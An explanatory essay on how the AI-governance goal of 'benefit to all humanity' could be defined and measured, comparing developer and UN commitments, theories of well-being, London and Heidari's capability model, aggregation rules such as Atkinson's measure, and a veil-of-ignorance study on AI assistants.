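# "Benefit to all humanity" in AI governance: what it could mean and how to turn it into measurable targets

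## What the phrase says and who uses it

"Benefit to all humanity" is a goal that AI companies, United Nations bodies and groups of researchers have set for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It usually means that everyone should gain from the technology, whoever builds it. The phrase appears in company charters, in a prospectus for a stock-market listing, in a list of principles with more than 3,500 signatures and in reports to the UN Secretary-General. People who use it seldom say what would count as success or failure. Operationalising the goal means replacing it with targets that people can observe and judge as met or not met. The first step is to examine the wording, because the commitments differ more than they seem to.

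Several of these commitments concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses a looser definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". An economist could try to check the first definition job by job, but the second doesn't specify what counts as smarter. Because OpenAI's mission is about AGI, the choice of definition affects when people can fairly ask whether the company has kept its word. Some other commitments cover all AI, and others cover only superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

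Economists also class AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and makes further inventions possible. Electricity is the standard example. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) say electrification sped up advances in healthcare and sanitation that contributed to a 23-year rise in average lifespan by the end of the twentieth century. They concede that many of the benefits reached people unevenly. Most of the good from such a technology comes indirectly, through what other people do with it, so it is hard to say how much of that good is due to the technology.

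### The commitments side by side

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. It states its purpose in the opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before offering shares to the public. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives its mission on the web page *Finding humour in AI* and makes a differently worded promise on its main company page.

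Outside the companies, the best-known text is the *AI Principles* of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technology. The 23 principles came out of a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, and a California resolution, available on the legislation database LegiScan, later copied them. Principle 23 closely follows a "common good principle" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. At the United Nations, the AI Advisory Body, which the Secretary-General formed in October 2023, used the language in its *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) and in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

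| Source | What it covers | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | AGI | to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |
| Anthropic, certificate of incorporation | Advanced AI | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" |
| Google DeepMind, mission | AI | "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" |
| Google DeepMind, company page | AI | "to ensure AI benefits everyone" |
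| Future of Life Institute, principle 14 | AI technologies | should "benefit and empower as many people as possible" |
| Future of Life Institute, principle 15 | Prosperity from AI | broad sharing, "to benefit all of humanity" |
| Future of Life Institute, principle 23 | Superintelligence | "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization" |
| Bostrom, common good principle | Superintelligence | development only "for the benefit of all of humanity" |
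| UN AI Advisory Body, 2023 | Governance of AI | "for the benefit of all humanity" |
| UN AI Advisory Body, 2024 | Governance of AI | "by and for the benefit of all" |

The last few words of each line matter most because they determine who is meant to benefit. In January 2016 OpenAI's stated aim was to benefit "humanity as a whole", which most naturally refers to the species or to some total. A total can rise even as many people lose. "All of humanity", taken strictly, means each person, so leaving even one district worse off breaks the commitment. But people also use the phrase loosely to mean the species, so a company that has used it can rely on the weaker meaning when the strict one becomes awkward. "As many people as possible" sets no minimum. Anyone who adopts it accepts that some people may not benefit, and how many depends on what counts as possible and at what cost.

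In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, Conn (2018) asked researchers about Principle 14. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, objected that the principle assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, which could approve severe harm to a small group if overall happiness rose. His example concerns total happiness, whereas the principle concerns the number of people who benefit, but the objection still applies because nothing in the wording protects those who don't benefit. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, wanted to add that people should benefit regardless of what they can afford. Susan Craw, an AI researcher, read the plural "technologies" as deliberate, meaning that AI as a whole should benefit people but any one system need not.

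The commitments also differ in what they require. OpenAI's mission uses the verb "ensure", which makes the company responsible for an outcome. The Charter loosens this, because OpenAI will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve that outcome. Anthropic's purpose describes how the company should act, which is to develop and maintain AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, and a company could do so throughout without that benefit following. Principle 23 and Bostrom's version set conditions on whether anyone may build superintelligence at all, so a project that exists for one state's advantage violates them from the start.

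Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, looked at copies of Anthropic's certificates and found that the 2021 version named "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions have "the long term benefit of humanity". The change replaced the only indication of what kinds of good the company had in mind with a time horizon, and a long horizon lets a company weigh losses today against gains decades away. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in the 318-page prospectus, where Anthropic also warns investors that it cannot assure them of achieving that purpose. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* thought that the company had wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it was benefiting society.

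OpenAI's more recent language is both more concrete and weaker. Altman and Pachocki want to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", and an outsider could in principle count how many people have one. On money, though, they write only that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity AI creates, which a person could have and still end up with nothing. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), a panel that advised the company on its charitable arm, reported that people had understandable questions about putting the mission into practice in a world where "all" too often ends up meaning "some". The commission's own consultations illustrate the difficulty, since the institutions it mentions represent more than 7 million people, all of them Americans.

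The UN body came closer than the others in the table to proposing a test. In its interim report, it called the extent to which AI helps to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals "a key measure of our success". UN member states have adopted these 17 goals for 2030, which cover poverty, health, education and other matters, so readers can look up what the UN means by "benefit". In that sentence, the body did not specify how much of the progress on each goal AI should supply, or by when.

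### How often anyone defines doing good

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), three ethicists at ETH Zurich, reviewed 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for AI, from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, and sorted their contents under eleven headings. One heading was beneficence, or doing good, which covered any use of terms such as "benefits", "well-being", "social good" or "common good". Even with this broad definition, beneficence appeared in only 41 of the 84 documents, compared with 73 for transparency, 68 for justice and fairness, and 60 for avoidance of harm.

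The reviewers attribute part of the gap between harm and good to negativity bias, people's tendency to give bad things more weight. A simpler reason may also be that a harm usually has a victim who can complain, while often nobody notices that a benefit never arrived.

Jobin and colleagues found that the documents that mentioned doing good rarely defined it. The exceptions defined it variously as sharper human senses, well-being and flourishing, peace and happiness, socio-economic opportunity, or economic prosperity. A wealthy but anxious society would score well on economic prosperity and badly on peace and happiness.

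The documents also differed on who should benefit. Private companies tended to speak of their customers. Going by the reviewers' citations, six documents named "humanity", four "everyone", two both of these, three "as many people as possible" and two "society", while one included "all sentient creatures" and others the planet or the environment. The reviewers cite one document under "humanity", "as many people as possible" and "the planet", which suggests that its drafters treated the phrases as interchangeable. As evidence of benefit, one document pointed to customer demand, while two called for new measures of human well-being. These approaches can give opposite results for the same product, since an app can be popular without being useful.

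Of the documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, the United States issued 20 and the United Kingdom 14, together more than a third. African and South American countries appeared only through international organisations, so the people writing about "everyone" came from a fairly narrow group of countries.

The review predates ChatGPT and the policy that followed it. The UN AI Advisory Body later looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. It also found that standards bodies had not agreed on definitions even for fairness, safety and transparency. Those terms are more technical than "benefit", and engineers had been working on them for years.

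### One product, several verdicts

An invented case shows the differences. Suppose a company releases a free AI app that answers medical questions, and a billion people use it. In its first year, it prevents 300,000 deaths by sending people to hospital in time and causes 20,000 by reassuring people who should have gone. Impressed, some health ministries close rural clinics to save money, and another 30,000 people, who have no internet connection, die as a result. The UN AI Advisory Body cited an estimate of more than 2.6 billion people offline in 2023.

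The net effect is 250,000 fewer deaths, so the app benefits humanity as a whole. It does not benefit "all of humanity" in the strict sense, since it caused 50,000 deaths and the people who lost their clinics got nothing in return. Whether it benefits "as many people as possible" depends on whether the company had the engineering and budget to offer the same advice over an ordinary telephone line, which would have reached people without the internet. On Craw's reading, the app doesn't have to benefit everyone by itself, as long as AI as a whole does. Someone who judges by Anthropic's wording would first ask how carefully the company had tested the app, and then how things would look in thirty years if medical schools had by then stopped training rural nurses.

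Behind these verdicts are six questions, and a person who wants to make the phrase definite has to answer all of them:

- What is the benefit a benefit in? For the adviser it might be years of life, money that families no longer spend on consultations, or people's ability to look after their own health.
- For whom? The candidates include users, everyone now alive and people not yet born.
- How do gains and losses add up? Someone has to say whether 300,000 rescues can make up for 50,000 deaths, and whether it matters that many of the deaths fell on the poor.
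- Who owes it? If the app is a gift, the company may withdraw it or start charging. If people have a claim to it, some company or government has to keep it running.
- Compared with what? Last year is one possibility, a world without the app is another, and a third is whatever the same money would have done for the clinics.
- What evidence would show it? A billion downloads would satisfy a company that trusts customer demand, and would tell a health ministry very little.

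The terms "indicator" and "target" help answer these questions. An indicator is a quantity that people measure because they think it tracks the goal. The number of weekly users of the adviser would be one indicator, and the share of sick children who see a nurse within a day would be another, probably better one. A target is a level that an indicator must reach by a date, with someone answerable for it. For example, the target might be that nine in ten sick children in a given district see a nurse within a day by 2030, with a named ministry and a named company answerable if only six in ten do. A company that publishes its user numbers without committing to reach a certain level by a certain date has an indicator but no target.

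A baseline is what an outcome is compared with, and changing it can change the measured benefit even when the outcome stays the same. Suppose deaths from the illnesses in question were already falling by 100,000 a year before the app came out, because of vaccines and cleaner water. A company that compares this year with last year will see 350,000 fewer deaths and may claim credit for all of them. Compared with what would have happened without the app (the counterfactual), there were 250,000 fewer deaths.

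## Deciding what counts as a benefit

A person can have more money, information or entertainment and still be worse off, so anyone who promises benefits has to decide what those benefits should improve. Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* reports that they usually sort theories of it into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. The capability approach, which owes as much to development economics as to philosophy, gives another answer.

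### Pleasant experience

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. Their best argument is that it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoyed it. A hedonist would credit AI with a drug that ends chronic pain, a shorter workday for someone who dislikes their job, and a funny video, each according to how long and how intensely it made people feel better.

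The standard objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that would give you, for the rest of your life, the experience of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, without your knowing you were plugged in. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not only to feel as if they were doing them.

Hedonists can reply that people would feel this way even if only pleasure mattered. People tend to miss pleasure when they chase it directly, and they enjoy an activity such as writing more when they think it has value of its own, because they become absorbed in it. The reaction against the machine may therefore be a useful habit of mind but poor evidence about what is good. But anyone who accepts this reply should also accept that an AI system offering a sufficiently pleasant simulated life would benefit its users.

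### Satisfied preferences

Desire theorists hold that people are better off when they get what they want. The person on Nozick's machine wanted to write a novel and only hallucinates one, so her desire goes unsatisfied. Economists like the theory for a more practical reason, which is that they can observe people's choices, unlike their pleasure, and can rank and price them. A company that cites customer demand as proof of benefit is relying on a desire theory. On this view, AI benefits people whenever it gets them something they want, from cheaper legal advice to a better video game.

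But people can get what they want and be no better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, so someone who keeps taking it satisfies a strong desire every day. Desire theorists reply that desires about one's life as a whole take priority, and most people would prefer a life without addiction.

Even those desires depend on what a person has experienced. People in harsh circumstances may stop wanting what they never expect to get. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* calls these "adaptive preferences". In a district that has never had a decent clinic, patients might be very satisfied with a mediocre AI medical adviser. Some desire theorists therefore ask what people would want if they were fully informed. This avoids treating the patients' satisfaction as proof of benefit,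 but it gives up the advantage that attracted economists, because nobody can infer informed desires from sales figures.

The philosopher John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her. Others conclude that some things are good for people whatever they want.

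### A list of goods

Objective list theorists take the second view. They hold that people are better off for having certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship. On this view, an AI tutor that teaches a pupil algebra has benefited her even if she hated every lesson. The theory fits the way people explain their own desires. Someone might want to write a great novel, for example, because she thinks it would be worth doing even if she didn't want to.

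Critics call such lists elitist, since whoever writes one may be imposing their own tastes on people who neither want nor enjoy the items. One reply is a hybrid theory, under which the goods count only if the person also enjoys or wants them. Another is to add autonomy to the list. List theorists can also reply that knowing what is good for people doesn't justify forcing it on them.

These replies address coercion better than they address who writes the list. A company that used the list to define benefit for all humanity would still have to say who had approved it, and the ethics documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed came from a narrow group of countries.

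### Capabilities

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen compared two people with the same resources, one of whom has a disability. She has to buy a wheelchair out of the same money and can use it only in accessible places, so she can do less than the other person. If she is also easily pleased, someone who judges benefit by total pleasure might give extra money to the other person. Sen proposed comparing what people are actually able to do and be, which he called their capabilities.

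*The Capability Approach* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a bicycle to explain how a resource becomes a capability. How much a bicycle helps someone get around depends on whether she can ride, whether her society lets women cycle and whether there are decent roads. Judged this way, the value of a free chatbot account to a farmer depends on whether she can read, whether the model handles her language and whether she has a signal. On this view, it also matters which options a person can have together. A poor single parent may be able to hold a job or look after her children, but not both. A tool that let her do both would be a benefit even if her income stayed the same.

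The main criticism of the capability approach is that it leaves open which capabilities matter. Even being able to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid is a capability. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum answers with a list of ten capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment, but this brings back the question of who writes the list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* adds Alison Jaggar's criticism that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power.

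Defenders reply that the approach is a framework whose users should choose the capabilities that suit their purpose, and that it leaves people free to decline what it makes available. The first reply works for a health ministry, which has a definite purpose, but a promise to benefit humanity doesn't specify one.

### London and Heidari's model

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) turns the capability approach into a formal model of how an AI system affects one person, such as an older woman whose memory is starting to fail.

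1. She has resources (x), such as money, books and perhaps an AI assistant. She has personal characteristics (c), such as eyesight and memory, and lives in a society (s) with certain norms, libraries and buses. A way of using her resources (f) produces a combination of things she does and is: b = f(x; s, c).
2. Her freedom (Q) is the set of every such combination within her reach.
3. Her "real freedom" is the part of Q in which she is at or above a minimum level of every basic capability. London and Heidari use Nussbaum's ten as their example. The minimum may vary with a person's characteristics, for instance with a profound disability, but not with her country or wealth.
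4. Each combination serves each of her considered goals to some degree, written v(b). This is a list of scores and not one number. Her "maximal life plans" (M) are the combinations that no other beats, where beating means doing at least as well on every goal and better on at least one.

An AI system may act on her only if it passes two tests. If she could live above the minimum before, she must still be able to. For every plan in M, she must still be able to reach something at least as good on all her goals. Passing both tests doesn't guarantee that the system is acceptable.

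London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it improves a person's options only as judged by her everyday preferences. A smart speaker that lets her play music without reaching for her phone would usually be a weak benefit. A benefit is meaningful, and counts as assistance, if it improves her basic capabilities or her maximal life plans. An assistant that plans meals within her budget and stops her buying the same things twice could do both, by protecting her health and letting her keep having friends over for dinner.

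An invented example shows how strict the second test is. A younger woman cares about career and family and scores her options out of ten on each. A demanding job gives her (8, 3), a part-time job (4, 7) and a dull job with long hours (3, 3). The first two are her maximal plans. If an AI assistant takes over some paperwork and the demanding job becomes (8, 5), it has assisted her. Suppose instead that her employer uses the assistant to turn the demanding job into (10, 4) and abolishes part-time posts. Her best total rises from 11 to 14, but no remaining option gives her a 7 for family, so the change fails. London and Heidari designed the model to rule out trades in which a gain on one goal offsets a loss on another.

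The definitions have two gaps that need fixing before they can be used as a checklist. First, the formula for improving basic capabilities compares new options with old ones that were already above the minimum. A person who had no such options can't satisfy it, although London and Heidari regard lifting people over a minimum as the most significant benefit. Second, the formula requires only that at least one option afterwards be better than at least one option before. Someone who already had a good option and a bad one meets that requirement even if nothing improved.

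The model allows paternalism, meaning interference for a person's own good, in rare cases. London and Heidari describe a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards a downtown train when he wants to go uptown, and his friend pulls him off. This is acceptable because the friend knows what the man would choose, the man is missing a fact, there is no time to tell him, and pulling him off is mild compared with the mistake. If any of these four conditions fails, the interference is one of five wrongs that London and Heidari name.

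| Wrong | What someone does to the person | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Overrides her choice for her own good without meeting the four conditions | A son installs a monitoring device for safety when his mother cares more about privacy |
| Coercion | Uses force, or threatens to make her worse off | Criminals lock her files with ransomware |
| Deception | Controls what she knows so that she chooses what suits them | A company lets users believe that its chatbot has feelings, and they confide in it |
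| Exploitation | Uses her for material gain, whatever happens to her plans | A platform profits from keeping her online at the expense of her health |
| Domination | Has enough power to get the choice they want, whatever she values | Whoever controls a news feed spreads misinformation to support a political movement |

London and Heidari apply the model to one person at a time and leave open whose benefit should come first. They also treat that person's values as fixed.

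### What people might share

Companies mostly promise to share AI itself, which can be a means to any of these goods. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that AI companies and commentators used "democratising AI" in four senses:

- Use: more people can use AI systems, because they are cheap and easy to operate.
- Development: more people help to build them. Over 1,000 volunteers around the world built the language model BLOOM, which works in 46 languages.
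- Profits: the money that AI companies make reaches people beyond their owners and staff.
- Governance: the people whom AI affects have a say in how others build, release and use it.

These aims can conflict. A drug-discovery tool is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but others could use it to find new poisons. Restricting it to a few laboratories would limit who can use and develop it, but everyone could still have the medicines. Wide release is also hard to undo, and restrictions can fail. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make it work) only with approved researchers, but someone leaked them within a week. Sharing profits can also conflict with letting others develop a model, since a company that gives its model away may have little profit to share.

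Seger and colleagues give governance priority over wider access, which they consider good only if the people it affects want it. Those people may vote to restrict it. A hedonist would value such a vote only for its effect on people's experiences. Someone who accepts Nussbaum's list could count a share in governance as a benefit in itself, because it gives people some control over their environment.

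### What the developers appear to mean

*Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) lists five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Democratization covers access for everyone and governance, since Altman wants democratic processes to settle key decisions. On profits, he suggests only that governments "may need to consider new economic models".

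Under empowerment, Altman hopes that AI will help everyone "achieve their goals, learn more, be happier and more fulfilled". The phrase combines satisfied desires, an item from an objective list (learning) and pleasant experience, and OpenAI could claim success if any one of them improved. Universal prosperity means a future "where everyone can have an excellent life". This is close to the language of capabilities, provided "can" means a real opportunity. OpenAI's *Public policy* page shortens the heading to "Prosperity", although the line below still refers to everyone.

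In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) says it has as many female users as male ones, and more who earn under $100,000 than over, which it describes as mirroring the global workforce. The income comparison is a weak test because the great majority of the world's workers earn less than $100,000. If only a little over half of OpenAI's users did, high earners would be heavily overrepresented.

Altman attributes OpenAI's purchases of "huge amounts of compute" to its belief in universal prosperity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* says the principles also serve to justify business decisions, and notes that OpenAI reserves the right to change course under the principle of adaptability. Altman does promise to be open about when, how and why the principles change.

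Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific about outcomes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He grouped the gains he hoped for under biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. This resembles an objective list. Outsiders could check parts of it, such as whether fewer people die of cancer, but agreeing on whether people had found more meaning would be much harder.

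### Avoided catastrophe

Altman's fourth principle, resilience, is about preventing harm. He expects AI to introduce new risks, such as models that make it easier to create a pathogen, and wants defences that work against any pathogen. A lower risk of catastrophe can be a benefit on all four accounts of well-being. It means less expected suffering, people want it, and it protects life and health. On the capability approach, people who are less exposed to a danger are better off even in years when nothing happens. Lower risk may also come closer than any product to benefiting everyone, because people don't need a subscription to be protected.

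Whether developers deserve credit for reducing a risk depends on where the risk came from. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic pandemic in the next decade would be 1% without AI. Suppose also that AI raises it to 3% by making pathogens easier to design, and that developers' safeguards bring it down to 1.5%. Developers could truthfully report that they had halved the risk, even though it would still be 50% higher than without AI.

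A careful developer can argue that its safeguards lowered the risk people face, because competitors would have released dangerous models anyway. That may be true of one company, but every developer can say the same about the others, and the industry as a whole would then get credit for reducing a danger it created.

London and Heidari distinguish between not making people worse off, which is the minimum for acceptable conduct, and improving their position, which earns merit. They don't apply this distinction to catastrophes, but it suggests a sensible way to count benefits there. A developer that contains a danger from its own models should record that as reducing a harm. A benefit would be a reduction in the 1% risk that existed anyway. If AI-designed vaccines cut that risk to 0.4%, and AI-made pathogens still added 0.5 points, the total would be 0.9% and people would be slightly safer than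 without AI. A health agency that defends people against a danger it had no part in creating can claim the whole reduction as a benefit.

The same accounts would show who loses. Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Users would then lose some access to AI because of a danger they had not created.

### A companion that users like

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend. Ana, an invented user, talks to hers for an hour most evenings and gives the app five stars. A year after installing it, she sees her friends once a month instead of once a week.

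The evidence on such apps is mixed. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a randomised study in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted a person reported less loneliness. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions, though unhappy people may also be more likely to seek it. Other experiments have found that companions relieve loneliness, at least briefly.

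A hedonist would compare Ana's evenings with the ones she would otherwise have had, and include any loneliness in later years. If the app is as pleasant as her friends were, a hedonist would have no other objection. The five-star rating reflects how the app feels at the time, so it misses longer-term effects. In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researcher Aledavood similarly warns users not to assume that what feels good now is good for them in the long term.

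On the simplest desire theory, the app benefits Ana because she chooses to open it every evening. A theorist who gives priority to desires about a whole life would ask whether she wants a life with close friends, and whether she would have installed the app if she had known what would happen. If she has since stopped wanting company, the theorist must decide whether to count what she wanted last year or what she wants now.

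An objective list theorist who counts friendship as a good would say Ana has lost something important, even though she likes the app. On a hybrid theory, it would matter whether she had enjoyed her friends' company.

On the capability approach, what matters is whether Ana could still see her friends if she wanted to. If they would be glad to hear from her on Friday, she has chosen a quieter life and her capabilities are intact. If they have stopped calling, or have companions of their own and no longer organise dinners, she has lost an option that she can't restore alone. The app would then be unacceptable by London and Heidari's second test, provided that close friendship was part of her best life plans and nothing else served those plans equally well. It would also be exploitative if the company kept her talking for revenue without regard to the effect on her. But the model treats her values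 as fixed, so it can't account for an app that slowly changes what she wants.

The company could limit Ana to an hour a day for her own good, but the limit would fail the conditions for justified paternalism because the company could tell her what is happening instead. A limit she sets herself avoids this problem. To find out whether she needs one, the company could ask her how many people she could phone on a bad evening, when she installs the app and again a year later.

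## Deciding who counts and how gains and losses are added up

Once a company or government has decided what it means by a benefit, it still needs an aggregation rule, which is a way to combine the gains and losses of different people. London and Heidari's two tests don't provide one because they apply to one person at a time. Someone who promises to benefit "all" could have any of five rules in mind: maximize the total, make nobody worse off, make every person better off, bring everyone up to a minimum, or give extra weight to people who are worse off.

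### Four plans for the same population

Suppose a population has four groups of equal size, with yearly incomes of $1,000, $4,000, $16,000 and $64,000 per person. The government can back one of four AI plans. Plan A gives professionals better tools and raises the top group's income to $80,000. Plan B offers farming advice by phone and doubles the poorest group's income. Plan C lowers prices, which is worth a 10% rise in income to everyone. Plan D automates clerical work, which raises the top group's income to $120,000 and cuts the second-poorest group's to $3,000.

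| Plan | Incomes | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest income | Groups that gain | Groups that lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 1, 4, 16, 64 | 21.25 | 8.00 | 1 | | |
| A | 1, 4, 16, 80 | 25.25 | 8.46 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2, 4, 16, 64 | 21.5 | 9.51 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1.1, 4.4, 17.6, 70.4 | 23.4 | 8.80 | 1.1 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 1, 3, 16, 120 | 35 | 8.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four incomes. Plans shaped like A and D are realistic. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, think it plausible that AI's benefits and harms will be distributed very unequally unless institutions change a great deal.

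Someone who wants the largest total picks D. One argument for D is that a larger total leaves more to share. Under D the top group gains 56 and the second-poorest group loses only 1. If the top group gave 1 to each of the two poorest groups, incomes would be 2, 4, 16 and 118, and no group would be worse off than under B. But the argument works only if the top group makes these transfers. If a government picks D because the winners could compensate the losers, but doesn't make them do it, the second-poorest group is left with a quarter less income.

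A rule against making anyone worse off excludes D and allows the other three. It protects people whose losses would be outweighed in a total, such as the rural patients who lost their clinics in the earlier medical app example. But it also forbids taking 1 from the richest group to double the income of the poorest, and it forbids almost any large technology, since some business will lose customers to it. It still allows A, which does nothing for three-quarters of the population.

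Only C makes everyone better off, so only C satisfies the strict reading of "benefits all of humanity". But under C, a person in the poorest group gains 100 dollars a year, and a person in the richest gains 6,400. A company could meet the strict reading with gains too small for most people to notice, so anyone who adopts that reading should also set a minimum gain.

Someone who wants everyone to reach a floor of 2 picks B, the only plan that achieves this. The main objection is that a floor doesn't account for how people above it fare, so it can't be used to choose between two plans that both bring everyone up to it. A floor can also mislead when no plan brings everyone up to it. If the floor were 5, every plan would leave two groups below it, so counting the people below it would show no difference between the plans. Yet the two poorest groups would fall short by a total of 4 under B and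 6 under D.

### Atkinson's measure

Giving extra weight to the worse off means that a dollar does more good in the poorest group than in the richest. To use this rule, someone has to say how much more. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a formula with one adjustable number, ε (epsilon), for how much society dislikes inequality. It gives the "equally-distributed equivalent", or EDE, which is the income that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everybody had it. For n people with incomes y₁ to yₙ:

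EDE = [(y₁^(1−ε) + y₂^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε))

When ε is 0, this is the ordinary mean, and a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. When ε is 1, the formula would divide by zero, and as ε approaches 1 the result approaches the geometric mean:

EDE = (y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ)^(1/n)

At ε = 1, equal percentage changes count equally, so doubling an income of 1 does as much good as doubling an income of 64. The starting population has a mean income of 21.25 and an EDE of 8, so a judge who accepts ε = 1 would give up as much as 62% of all income to have the rest shared equally. As ε grows very large, the EDE approaches the lowest income in the population, and only the poorest group matters.

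B scores highest on the geometric mean, at 9.51. D scores 8.71, above the 8 for doing nothing, even though it takes a quarter of the income of people who are already poor. This is because the top group's income rises by 87.5%, which outweighs the loss in percentage terms. Someone who chose the geometric mean to protect the poor might be surprised. At ε = 2, D scores worse than doing nothing, 2.85 against 3.01, while B scores 4.83.

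Several values of ε are worth trying before anyone settles on a rule. At 0.5, the four plans rank in the same order as they do by the mean, with D first and B last. B overtakes D when ε is just under 0.9, and D becomes worse than doing nothing at about 1.24. Someone who is sure that D is worse than doing nothing therefore holds an ε above about 1.24. Who should choose ε for everyone is a separate question that belongs with setting targets.

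Atkinson also defined an inequality index, which is 1 minus the EDE divided by the mean. It is a poor target on its own, because it improves when the rich lose money and nobody gains. If the top group's income fell from 64 to 16, the index would improve from 0.62 to 0.39, while the EDE would fall from 8 to 5.66. The EDE rises only if somebody's income does, so it is the safer number to report. But when ε is 1 or more, a single person with no income brings the EDE to zero, so statisticians have to decide how to treat such people.

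### A chance of gaining and an actual gain

Altman and Pachocki offer everyone a share in AI's prosperity, but that share is only a chance of gaining. Suppose a programme has enough money to raise the income of one of four groups by 16, and the government draws lots to choose the group. Before the draw, each group has an expected gain of 4, so everyone's prospects improve, but three of the groups end up with no gain.

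Economists and philosophers call the first view ex ante (before the event) and the second ex post (after it). The two can give very different scores. Judged by what each group can expect, the lottery is as good as giving every group 4 for certain, and both have a geometric mean of 15.3. Judged by what people end up with, the lottery's four possible results have geometric means that range from 8.46 to 16.2 and average 11.5.

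The case for judging by people's chances is strongest when the benefit can't be divided. If a hospital has one place in a trial of an AI-designed drug and a hundred patients who need it equally, no outcome could help them all, and drawing lots treats them all with respect. The case is weaker for money, which the government could have split. Someone who loses a draw has done nothing wrong, so a defender of chances can't justify the loss by saying that people are responsible for what they do with an opportunity.

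Claims about fair chances are also hard to check, but results over many rounds can help. If four groups have equal odds, the probability that the poorest group wins none of twenty independent draws is about 0.3%. If a company has offered "opportunities" for years and nearly all the winners came from the richest group, the chances probably weren't equal. Some people will have had no phone, and others won't have spoken a language the product supported.

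### Choosing a rule without knowing your place

John Rawls proposed that a fair way to choose principles is to imagine choosing them from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position you will have in society. He thought people would protect the worst position in case it turned out to be theirs. They would therefore choose the principle, quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, that inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". The economist John Harsanyi expected people to choose the highest average well-being instead. People would choose Plan B by Rawls's reasoning and Plan D by Harsanyi's, at least if an extra dollar did everyone the same amount of good.

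Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this with AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*. They ran five online studies with 2,508 participants in the United Kingdom and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a bonus. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest. Participants chose between two principles for the assistant. It could maximise the total harvest by helping the players with the best fields, or it could help the most disadvantaged players. Before making this choice, some participants learned which field they had, while the others learned only afterwards.

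| Study | What was different | People analysed | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off, veil against no veil (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participants read a description of the harvest | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Participants played the harvest as a live game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew that the other players were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
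| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 196 | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

If half of an informed group chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of a veiled group did. It doesn't mean that 2.6 times as many people made that choice. The two larger studies give smaller and more precise estimates than study 1, so they are a better guide to the size of the effect.

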